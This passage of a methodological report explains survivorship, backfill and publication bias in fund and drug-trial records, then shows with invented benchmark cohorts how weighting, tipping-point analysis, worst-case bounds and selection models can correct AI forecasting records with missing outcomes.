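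A different closure rule has the opposite effect. Among the 300 survivors in the earlier example, every fund that lost in the first year gained in the second, because otherwise it would have closed. The first-year winners averaged zero in the second year. An investor relying on these data would conclude, just as wrongly, that it is better to buy losers.

Carpenter and Lynch examined both effects with simulated funds in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*. False reversals appeared when closure depended on several years of performance, even if some funds were riskier than others. When closure depended on one period, the false persistence was always smaller than the persistence researchers had found in real funds.

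Real US funds fit the second pattern. Carhart and colleagues sorted them by their alpha over the previous three years. In the full data, the top tenth then beat the bottom tenth by 0.36 percentage points a month, but among survivors the gap was only 0.19. Leaving out the missing funds therefore made performance look less persistent rather than more. Most of the persistence came from bad funds that stayed bad, since the top tenth had an alpha of about zero afterwards.

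Brown and colleagues' argument is still a good reason to distrust two strong results in a row from a bold forecaster if other bold forecasters dropped out after one failure. But an auditor needs to know when forecasters dropped out before concluding that the record exaggerates consistency.

### Good histories that arrive late

Selection also affects which funds enter a database. Hedge funds are private investment funds that don't have to publish their results, but many report to commercial databases to attract investors. A manager can run a fund for three years without reporting its results, then list it only if it has done well. The database then adds the earlier returns, which creates backfill bias.

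*The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) cites an estimate that backfilled returns are 7.3 percentage points a year higher than returns after listing. The bias in a fund's whole record is this difference times the share of the record that is backfilled. If two of a fund's six years are backfilled, the bias is 7.3 × 2/6, or about 2.4 points a year.

Researchers often try to remove backfill bias by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's returns. Jorion and Schwarz found that 60% of funds had more than 12 months of backfill and 40% had more than 24. Deleting 24 months reduced the share of backfilled returns by only 28%. The remaining backfill made small and young funds look better than others, because funds tend to be small and young before they list in a database.

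A forecaster who publicises old predictions once they come true does the same thing. Suppose someone makes ten private predictions and publishes only the five that come true. They then make ten public predictions, and five of those come true. The published record shows ten hits out of 15, or 67%, although the forecaster was right half the time. Adding predictions late can also make forecasters look worse. For example, the AI Forecast Ledger added Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists five years after its deadline.

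The remedy is to count only a fund's returns after its listing date or, for forecasts, only predictions that were public before their outcomes were known. This discards some genuine results, since a fund may have had outside investors before it listed, but Jorion and Schwarz consider that a minor drawback.

Many databases don't record when funds were listed, which is a bigger difficulty. One major database, TASS, stopped recording listing dates in 2011, and most analysis software treats the blank field as a sign that nothing was backfilled. Jorion and Schwarz estimate the missing dates from funds' identification numbers, which usually follow the order of entry. A fund must be operating when it enters, so the lifespans of funds with neighbouring numbers narrow down the date. An archived copy of the page can similarly narrow down a forecast's date.

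### What the other remedies cost

A database that keeps dead funds can still lack some of their returns. The CRSP database, a standard source for research on US funds, has "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. Elton and colleagues checked it against the 1976 cohort and found that it listed the dead funds but had no monthly returns for 51 small funds, all but one of which had merged or closed. A study limited to funds with complete monthly data would overstate average alpha by about 0.36 points a year.

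Researchers can avoid this problem by studying only funds that had at least $15 million at the start, because CRSP has nearly complete returns for them. Size at the start does not depend on later performance, so the restriction adds no bias, but the results then do not cover small funds.

Fixing a cohort at the start prevents researchers from choosing its members with hindsight, but the cohort leaves out anything that appears later. The 1976 cohort contains no funds launched in the 1980s, and a 2021 cohort of AI benchmarks would contain neither SWE-bench Verified nor Cybench. Starting a new cohort every year solves this, but researchers then have to follow several cohorts at once.

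**Using returns up to closure** keeps the evidence from dead funds, but averaging each fund's returns first and then taking the mean across funds can understate performance. Suppose 100 funds without skill are equally likely to gain or lose 10 points each year, and the 50 that lose in the first year close. Those 50 funds each average −10. The other 50 average zero in their second year, so their two-year average is +5. The mean of the 100 funds' averages is −2.5, although the expected return was always zero.

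This is reverse survivorship bias. Unlucky funds close before later returns can raise their averages, while lucky funds stay open long enough for later returns to lower theirs. CFA Institute (2013) summarises research estimating the bias at 0.43 to 0.62 percentage points a year for mutual funds. In the example, weighting all 150 yearly returns equally gives the correct average, zero. If forecasters quit after bad results, an auditor who wants the average error should likewise weight forecasts equally, rather than forecasters.

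The treatment of dead funds is still in dispute. The SPIVA scorecard, a regular report from S&P Dow Jones Indices, counts how many actively managed funds beat a matching market index and treats every fund that disappears as a failure. A 2026 study by Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley instead uses each fund's returns up to its exit. According to the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), SPIVA found that 15% of US stock funds beat their index over the five years to 2024, while the study found that 43% of the money in such funds did.

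The association, which represents investment advisers, supported the study. The study made two other changes: it weighted funds by size and compared them with real index funds, which charge fees. The 28-point difference therefore does not measure the effect of dead funds alone.

Robin Powell, who works for a firm that recommends index funds, reports more direct evidence from Jeffrey Ptak of the research company Morningstar. Of 78 high-yield bond funds that disappeared over 20 years, 32 (41%) were ahead of their index at the time. Powell still defends SPIVA's rule, partly because most of those 32 were short-lived. Ptak's totals offer little support for this, since they imply that the 32 lasted 89 months on average and the others 98.

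Powell's better argument is that investors in a closed fund have to put their money somewhere else, and that the fund's past returns don't show how the new investment will perform. SPIVA's rule suits the question of whether a fund lasted and beat its index, but it is too harsh as a measure of how well managers did while their funds existed.

### Where benchmarks differ from funds

Fund research applies most directly to forecasters and forecasting methods. Like funds, they tend to disappear after bad results, so those that remain probably look more skilful than the whole group was. Benchmarks also fall out of use when models master them, so the bias can be in either direction.

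Some financial records lose successes as well as failures. Hedge funds that perform poorly may stop reporting to hide their results, but Swedroe (2015), in *Revisionary Hedge Fund History*, notes that some successful funds don't report either, because they are closed to new investors. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, studied an Indian index of small companies, which a stock can leave by shrinking or by growing too large. Of 1,437 stocks that Ranse placed in the index between 2016 and 2025, 33.1% had outgrown it, 33.2% had shrunk and 16.1% had left the stock exchange. The successful exits did not cancel the bias, since the current members returned 26.2% a year, compared with 21.2% for all 1,437.

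The size of that gap is doubtful. Ranse had no official lists of past members, and to reconstruct them ranked stocks by the value of shares traded, not by company size. Ranse reports that this method identified all 252 current members, but the method selects only 250 stocks at a time.

Ranse could look up the price of a stock after it left the index. Fund researchers can similarly look for missing returns, because those returns once existed and somebody often printed them. But a dropped benchmark has no later results to find if nobody ran it on newer models.

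In a hypothetical record of 100 benchmark forecasts, 60 have outcomes, with a mean signed error of +5 points. The other 40 concern benchmarks that were dropped. Their mean error would have been +15 points on benchmarks that models mastered and −10 on those that models failed, so the effect of leaving these forecasts out depends heavily on why the benchmarks were dropped.

| Dropped after models mastered them | Dropped after models failed on them | Mean error of the missing forty | Bias in the record |
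|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | +8.75 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| 10 | 30 | −3.75 | +3.5 |

In the first case, forecasters underestimated progress by more than the record shows. In the other two, they underestimated it by less.

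## How medicine measures the effect of missing trials

Drug trials that never appear in a journal usually still produce results, which regulators may have. Medical researchers can therefore compare the published record with a nearly complete one.

Publication bias is selection bias that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the term "file drawer problem" to Robert Rosenthal. In 1979 he described the worst case, in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance and the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

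### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and later submit the results. A failed trial stays on the FDA's list, and the company can't replace a disappointing outcome with a better one.

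In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files to find 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they could not find one.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
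|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 journal articles, 48 (94%) reported positive results. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. The missing trials explain only about half of this gap, because the FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) to be positive. The rest comes from the 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as successful.

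The effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores, shows the same two distortions. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached journals had an average effect of 0.37 and the others 0.15. Finding every missing trial would therefore have removed only about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, because the other 0.04 came from the way articles reported the published trials. The bias formula also gives 0.06 for the missing trials, since they had 27% of the patients and 0.27 × (0.37 − 0.15) ≈ 0.06.

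All 12 drugs still did better than placebo in the combined FDA data. Turner and colleagues also probably counted as missing some trials that had appeared in articles covering several trials. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, which used the FDA's files to study six antidepressants, points out that they omit trials run after approval. The material the FDA released also lacked the average improvement for nine trials that found no significant benefit.

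*Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions, so the problem extends beyond depression. It may have become smaller. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials openly, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation halved from 0.10 to 0.05. These figures are fragile because they rest on so few trials. Five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, and the inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

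### Before and after registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators declare a trial's main outcome, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

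Missing trials can't explain much of this, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators used to measure many outcomes and then present the most favourable one as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one, so almost half could have claimed success if their investigators had been free to choose the main measure afterwards.

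Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. In their data, registration coincides exactly with the date, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

The main outcomes changed as well. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure. This change does not fully explain the drop in successes, because among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack, about half succeeded before 2000 and only one in 21 afterwards.

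Timing is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened, so they must have registered partway through. Registration could have prevented those investigators from changing the main outcome after they registered, but not earlier. Registration probably accounts for part of the decline, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

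### Switching outcomes after registration

Registering a trial's outcomes restrains investigators only if somebody checks the published article against the registration. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found discrepancies in 58 (87%).

Many of these concerned minor outcomes, and the articles reported 76% of the planned main outcomes correctly. But they left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one they received.

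Switching does not always make the treatment look better. In an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, it favoured significant results in about half of the trials. The 87% therefore measures how often articles departed from the plan, not how much those departures inflated their results.

The equivalent in forecasting is to change how a question resolves, as the State of AI Report did when it broadened its prediction about a chip maker. Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that the article openly declared, because investigators often have good reasons to depart from a plan. The same standard would work well in forecasting, where an auditor can accept a substitute data source if the record shows the original wording, the change and the reason for it.

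### Stopping at a high point

Investigators sometimes end a trial early because the treatment appears to work. This can be the ethical choice, since it lets other patients have the treatment sooner. But early results fluctuate, and a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not stopped early. The comparison used the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a relative risk of 0.8, a reduction of 20%, the stopped trials would show about 0.57, a reduction of 43%.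 The gap was widest for stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

Several statisticians objected in an exchange of letters, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued that Bassler and colleagues had sorted the trials by their results, which would produce a gap by itself. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that an average over all trials is sound, and that leaving out those stopped early would bias it.

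An invented example shows what each side gets right. Researchers run 100 trials of a useless treatment. Each half of a trial is equally likely to show a 10-point benefit or a 10-point harm, and a trial stops halfway if its first half shows a benefit.

- Fifty trials stop, all with a result of +10.
- The other fifty had −10 in the first half and average zero in the second, so their mean result is −5.

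The stopped trials overstate the benefit by 10 points, as Bassler and colleagues would expect. The gap between the two groups is 15 points, which exaggerates that overstatement, and dropping the stopped trials would make a useless treatment look harmful. Averaging all 150 half-trials equally gives the correct effect, zero. This bias runs in the opposite direction to reverse survivorship bias in funds.

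When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85 instead of 0.71. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided having to choose a comparison by simulating a million trials in which they knew the true effect. They found that the bias matters mainly when trials have few events. In typical stopped trials, with about 72 events, the true reduction in risk was roughly two thirds of the observed one. In much larger trials, with about 588 events, the typical overestimate was only 2.3 percentage points.

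People do something similar when they declare a forecast beaten as soon as a score passes it. Suppose the forecast is a top score of 80% on a 100-question test, and the best models would average 77% over many such tests. Each model has about a 20% chance of scoring 81% or more by luck. If five of them take the test and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one beats the forecast is about two in three. A trial that continues can average out its early luck, but a benchmark record preserves it because lower scores do not replace the highest one. Retesting the record holder on fresh questions would show how much of its lead was luck.

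The timing of the announcement adds a second bias, because forecasts that no model has beaten yet stay out of the record, just as open date questions do. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, states that stopping a trial at a planned size or date is unlikely to introduce bias, whereas stopping because of the results so far can happen when the data are at a random extreme. Forecast reviews should also take place on dates that do not depend on the scores.

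### Inferring missing studies from published ones

When nobody has a full list of studies, researchers try to infer what is missing from the ones that are available. They start with a meta-analysis, which combines many studies' results into a weighted average, and often draw a **funnel plot**, which shows each study's effect from left to right and its precision from bottom to top. Large studies cluster near the average at the top, and small ones scatter widely below. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the bottom left of the funnel is empty.

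An empty corner in a funnel plot can have causes other than missing trials. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students*, a meta-analysis with a lopsided funnel, mentions real differences between studies and the lower quality of some small ones as possible causes. Trials can also be missing when the funnel is symmetrical. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plotted the published trials from Turner's 2008 data and found no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing.

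**Trim-and-fill** uses the funnel plot to correct the average effect for missing studies. *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life* explains that the method removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, and recalculates the average. The method then puts the removed studies back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each. Suppose three large studies found effects of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and two small ones found 0.60 and 0.70. The simple average of all five is 0.44. Removing the two small studies lowers the average to 0.30, so their mirror images would be at 0.00 and −0.10.

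The method assumes that a complete set of studies would be symmetrical and that the missing ones are the most extreme on one side. If either assumption is wrong, it adds studies that never existed. *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model* (2025) cites simulations in which the method often found "missing" studies when there was no bias.

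PET-PEESE fits a line or curve through the studies' effects and standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero to estimate the effect an infinitely large study would find. It assumes that small studies differ from large ones only because of selective publication. If small trials enrolled sicker patients who really benefited more, the method would remove part of that benefit as if it were bias.

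**Selection models** assume a rule that links a study's result to its chance of publication, often with a jump at the threshold for statistical significance. Suppose journals contain 16 significant results averaging 0.50 and four non-significant ones averaging 0.10, for an overall average of 0.42. If significant results are four times as likely to be published, each non-significant study stands for four, and the corrected average is 0.30. If they are ten times as likely, it is 0.21. The model usually has to estimate this ratio from the published studies, so if only one or two are non-significant, the correction depends almost entirely on them.

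Weighting the published antidepressant trials by the right ratio would still have overstated the share that were positive. Positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a way that agreed with the FDA. Counting each of the three trials published as unsuccessful 12 times gives 48 positive trials out of 84, or 57%. The true share was 51%, and the estimate is higher because 11 of the 48 were not really positive.

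### How well the corrections work

These methods use different features of the data, so they can give very different results. *Effectiveness of savoring interventions*, a meta-analysis of trials that taught people to savour good experiences, found an average effect of 0.51. Two selection models showed no sign of bias, which would suggest that the training works well, but PET-PEESE gave a corrected effect close to zero.

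The methods are most likely to disagree when there are few studies, because one unusual result can skew a funnel plot or change a selection model's ratio. *Sorting the mind*, a plan for a review of nerve stimulation, therefore uses PET-PEESE and selection models only for sets of at least ten studies, and drops trim-and-fill from its main assessment. But even with hundreds of results, *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) found in simulations, tests for bias often miss it unless the data fit the test's assumptions.

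Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, compared many corrections for publication bias on the same simulated data. Every correction except RoBMA, which averages over several models of publication bias, produced significant results so often when there was no effect that a significant result was weak evidence of one. A nonsignificant result was more informative. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, but the simulated data came from other researchers' studies.

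Large replications make it possible to test bias corrections on real data, because many laboratories follow one plan and report the results whatever they are. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of meta-analyses with such replications on 15 psychology topics. On average, the meta-analyses found effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, and applying trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE or a selection model did not bring them meaningfully closer. One possible reason is that each method had to estimate the severity of the bias from the same small set of studies it was correcting. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in the effects, since the replications did not always use the same methods or kinds of participants as the original studies.

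Li and colleagues instead assumed a severity, which researchers can base on evidence from many other meta-analyses. In simulations and two replications with infants, this made the prediction intervals more reliable but did not fully repair them. In one of the replications, the intervals from every version of the method still contained too few of the results.

### What AI forecasting lacks

Turner and colleagues could look up the missing trials for their antidepressant comparison, so they needed no theory about why those trials went missing. A register of every trial that researchers started is more useful than a statistical correction, even if it lacks many results. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, only 36% of completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov for 2007 had posted results there, and fewer had in earlier years. But an auditor with the register knows which trials to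 look for and what share of results is missing, and has to estimate only the missing results.

No regulator holds a full list of AI forecasts and benchmark scores. The FDA can demand a full list of a drug's trials because companies need its approval, but AI developers can run a benchmark on a new model without publishing the score, and anyone can make a prediction without registering it. Forecasting platforms come closest to a full list because they can list every question they have opened, but they miss forecasts made elsewhere and scores that developers never published. Registering more forecasts in advance would help with future records, but it cannot recover forecasts missing from past ones.

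The medical corrections are also hard to apply to AI forecasts because they usually assume that the missing results are disappointing ones, whereas AI benchmarks drop out after successes as well as failures.

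## Correcting a record with missing outcomes

Even after a thorough search, an auditor will usually have some forecasts without outcomes. Several statistical methods can correct for the gaps, or at least show how much they matter, without assuming that the missing results were disappointing. This invented cohort of 100 benchmark forecasts will serve to compare them:

| Benchmarks | Forecasts | With outcomes | Missing | Mean signed error (points) | Outcomes above forecast |
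|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 40 | 36 | 4 | +12 | 30 |
| Obscure | 60 | 12 | 48 | +2 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 48 | 52 | +9.5 | 36 |

### Weighting the outcomes that exist

Prominent benchmarks make up 40% of the cohort but 75% of the outcomes, so they have too much influence on the mean of +9.5. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by giving more weight to outcomes of a kind that is usually missing. If *e* is a forecast's signed error and *p* is the chance that a forecast like it has an outcome, then

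weighted mean = Σ(*e* / *p*) / Σ(1 / *p*)

where both sums cover only the forecasts with outcomes. The chance is 0.9 for prominent benchmarks and 0.2 for obscure ones, so the weights are 1.11 and 5. Each obscure outcome stands for five forecasts. The weighted errors add up to 480 for the prominent group and 120 for the obscure group, and dividing by 100 gives a mean of +6.0.

This correction is right if the missing and observed forecasts within each group are alike on average. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". *Analysis of Incomplete Data Using Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators* explains that this means measured characteristics can account for which outcomes are missing. Here the only measured characteristic is prominence. In effect, the method gives the 52 missing forecasts a mean error of +2.8.

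The assumption fails if people publish results on obscure benchmarks mainly when a new model does well. If the 48 missing obscure forecasts had a mean error of −6, the true mean for the cohort would be about +2.2, and weighting would have removed only half of the bias.

*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (Eriksson, 2026) shows this failure in a simulation of 8,000 patients who fill in health questionnaires. The true effect of treatment was 0.8 points, and patients' chance of dropping out depended partly on the score they would have reported. The estimated effect was 1.21 without weighting and 1.22 with it. The 95% interval, 0.69 to 1.74, includes the true value, so some of the error may be due to chance, but weighting didn't reduce it.

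The auditor should define the groups using facts from the day of the forecast, such as how many developers had reported the benchmark and what it cost to run. Smaller groups make the assumption more plausible but contain fewer outcomes, and weighting cannot represent a group that has none. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, warn that when many cases are missing, a poor model of which ones are missing can cause serious bias.

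Large weights also make the result depend on a few cases. If one obscure outcome were 40 points higher, the weighted mean would rise by 2 points and the unweighted mean by only 0.8. Eriksson recommends capping the largest weights. Capping weights at 3 in this cohort would give a mean of +7.3, which is less sensitive to single outcomes but closer to the uncorrected figure.

### How different the missing forecasts would have to be

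A tipping-point analysis measures how far the missing outcomes would have to differ from expectations to overturn a conclusion. The 48 observed errors add up to 456 points. For the cohort's mean to be zero, the 52 missing errors would have to add up to −456, an average of −8.8. That is 11.5 points below the +2.8 assumed in the weighting.

Whether −8.8 is plausible depends on why the outcomes are missing. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 7.1 points too high, so misses of about this size happen, but an average of −8.8 over 52 benchmarks would mean that progress fell short of the forecasts on most of them. That could be true if researchers dropped those benchmarks because models had stopped improving on them.

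The auditor can vary the assumption separately for different kinds of missing outcome. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes such a two-way analysis for two drug trials, evoke and evoke+. Suppose researchers dropped 20 of the 52 benchmarks because models had mastered them, and the mean error on those would have been +10. The other 32 would then need a mean error of −20.5 to bring the cohort's mean down to zero, which is much harder to believe.

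Each conclusion has its own tipping point. The claim that forecasts were at least 5 points too low on average fails if the missing errors average less than about +0.8, which is only two points below the average assumed in the weighting. So the cohort supports the claim that forecasters underestimated progress fairly well, but gives little support to the claim that they did so by 5 points or more.

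For a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Eriksson calls a result stable if the missing scores would have to be more than 10 points worse than expected to change the conclusion, and unstable if less than 5 points would change it. These thresholds are illustrative, and they suit simulated scores that typically vary by about 8 points. Benchmark errors can vary far more. The four errors in Steinhardt's 2022 contest ranged from −3.8 to +37.6, so a tipping point 11.5 points away is less reassuring than it would be for the questionnaire.

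A tipping-point analysis is simple to calculate, but Eriksson found none in 61 studies of patient questionnaires from 2018 to 2024. Twenty-four of the studies had no stated strategy for missing data.

### What the record shows without assumptions

Worst-case bounds give the full range of answers that the missing outcomes allow. Progress exceeded 36 of the 48 forecasts with known outcomes, or 75%. For the full cohort of 100, the share is between 36%, if progress exceeded none of the 52 forecasts with missing outcomes, and 88%, if it exceeded all of them.

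The economist Charles Manski published an analysis of this kind in 1989. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains it with Manski's example of a study of how many homeless people have a home six months later, in which researchers can find only some of them again. The range for a share is always as wide as the fraction of missing cases, here 52 percentage points. Collecting more forecasts doesn't narrow the range if the same fraction lack outcomes.

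Critics often complain that such ranges are too wide to be useful. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reports that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach in 1954 but later dismissed it for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest report of what the data show, and that stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers.

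Even this wide range rules out the claim that progress beat nine forecasts in ten, and the claim that it beat fewer than a third. The range is much narrower for prominent benchmarks, at 75% to 85%, so progress certainly beat most of those forecasts. For obscure benchmarks it is 10% to 90%, so we know almost nothing about how often progress beat those forecasts.

Bounds on a mean are harder to get, because they require limits on how large each missing error could be. Benchmark scores usually run from 0 to 100. If the 52 missing forecasts predicted an average score of 60, their mean error lies between −60 and +40, and the cohort's mean lies between −26.6 and +25.4. That range is useless, but an auditor can often improve on it by treating old top scores as lower limits:

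| Average of the last recorded scores | Lowest possible mean error, missing forecasts | Lowest possible mean error, whole cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | −60 | −26.6 |
| 45 | −15 | −3.2 |
| 55 | −5 | +2.0 |

In the last case, the forecasts were too low on average, whatever the missing benchmark results were. Old scores are therefore worth looking up before trying anything more elaborate.

The auditor can also narrow the range by choosing some of the missing cases at random and making a special effort to find their outcomes. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, developed this method for experiments. Suppose the auditor picks 26 of the 52 missing forecasts, recovers 20 outcomes, and finds that 12 were above forecast. Progress beat 12 of the 26 forecasts if the other six outcomes were all below forecast,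 and 18 if they were all above. Applying those shares to all 52 gives a range of 60% to 72% for the whole cohort. Sampling error adds about seven points on either side, but progress still beat a majority of the forecasts.

The choice has to be random because the outcomes that are easiest to find may be unusual. Coppock and colleagues also assume that the extra effort does not change the outcomes, which may not be true for new runs of old benchmarks.

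### Modelling why results went unreported

Weighting cannot correct for developers who publish a score only because it is good. The economist James Heckman's selection model tries to, by estimating two equations together:

a forecast has an outcome if *h* + *u* > 0, where *h* = *a* + *bx* + *cz*

signed error = *d* + *gx* + *v*

Here *x* stands for known characteristics such as prominence, *z* is a factor that affects reporting but not the forecast error, and *u* and *v* stand for everything else. If *u* and *v* tend to be high together, results are more likely to appear when progress was faster than forecast. The average of *v* among the reported cases is then not zero but

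*k* × φ(*h*) / Φ(*h*)

where φ(*h*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *h*, and Φ(*h*) is the area to its left, which equals the chance of reporting. The ratio is large when reporting is rare. It is about 0.2 for the prominent benchmarks, 90% of which have outcomes, and 1.4 for the obscure ones. The constant *k* gives the strength and direction of the selection.

| *k* (points) | Corrected mean, prominent | Corrected mean, obscure | Corrected mean, cohort |
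|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +13.0 | +9.0 | +10.6 |
| 0 | +12.0 | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| +5 | +11.0 | −5.0 | +1.4 |

If selection doesn't depend on the result itself, the model gives the same answer as weighting. Otherwise the answer depends almost entirely on *k*, which can't be estimated from the cohort. The ten-point gap between prominent and obscure benchmarks might come from selective reporting or from a real difference in how well people forecast them. Adding more characteristics to *x* may not solve this. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) explains that the ratio is often close to a straight line in practice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of selection from the ordinary effects of the same characteristics.

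The model therefore needs *z*. Suppose a foundation picks half of 600 obscure benchmarks by lottery and pays to run the newest models on them. Results appear for 150 of the 300 funded benchmarks, with a mean error of −1, and for 30 of the 300 unfunded ones, with a mean error of +4. The lottery made the two groups alike, so apart from chance, the five-point difference must come from selection. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.80 for the funded group and 1.75 for the unfunded group, so *k* is 5 / 0.95, or about 5.2. The corrected mean for all 600 is −1 − 5.2 × 0.80, or about −5.2, so the published results in both groups made progress look better than it was.

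*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) applied this idea to a survey in rural South Africa in which only 45% of women agreed to an HIV test. One factor was a food voucher, which the survey team introduced in the last ten weeks to encourage participation. Among people who took the test, HIV was more common in those who had received a voucher, which suggests that reluctant people were more likely to have the virus. The other factor was who conducted the interview, since some interviewers persuaded more people than others.

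| Method | Estimated share of women with HIV |
|---|---|
| Tested women only | 27% |
| Filling in missing results from known characteristics | 28% |
| Selection model with both factors | 37% (95% interval 33% to 41%) |
| Worst-case bounds, with sampling error | 12% to 68% |

The second method, like weighting, assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it changed the estimate almost not at all. The selection model changed it a lot, but nobody knows the true figure, and the team did not assign vouchers or interviewers at random. The choice of factor can also matter a lot. For men, the preferred version of the model gave 33% using the voucher alone and 21% using both factors, though the 33% estimate was very imprecise.

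Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, applied similar corrections to other HIV surveys. Estimated HIV prevalence rose from 12.3% to 20.1% for Zambian men, close to an earlier study's 21%, but only from 14.8% to 15.1% for Zimbabwean men. This shows that the method does not always find a large bias and that different researchers can get similar results from it, but not that those results are correct. Clark and Houle also had difficulty fitting the model to a survey with few missing cases.

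Economists often struggle to find a credible *z*, as *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes, and benchmarks are a particularly difficult case:

- The cost of running a benchmark affects whether anyone reports a score. But expensive tests often involve long tasks for AI agents, which may be harder to forecast.
- A public leaderboard makes reporting easier, but it also attracts people who try to raise the score.
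- A leaderboard might go stale because its maintainer changed jobs, which has nothing to do with AI progress. This is the most promising of the three, but maintainers may be more willing to leave a project that has lost its interest.

*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) offers a model that doesn't need *z*, but it requires other assumptions and at least one characteristic that varies continuously. Creating *z* in advance is safer. DiNardo, Matsudaira and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition*, suggest randomly varying how hard researchers try to reach each participant. They tested this on a US housing experiment with complete administrative records and got estimates similar to those from the full records. This is better evidence than the HIV studies offer, because the estimates could be compared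 with a reliable answer.

### Lucky forecasters

A record with every outcome can still exaggerate the skill of the forecasters at the top. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) explains that the largest of many noisy estimates are likely to be too large. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each result towards the average. The formula in Walters's *Empirical Bayes Methods* amounts to

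corrected result = average + *B* × (result − average)

*B* = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance from luck)

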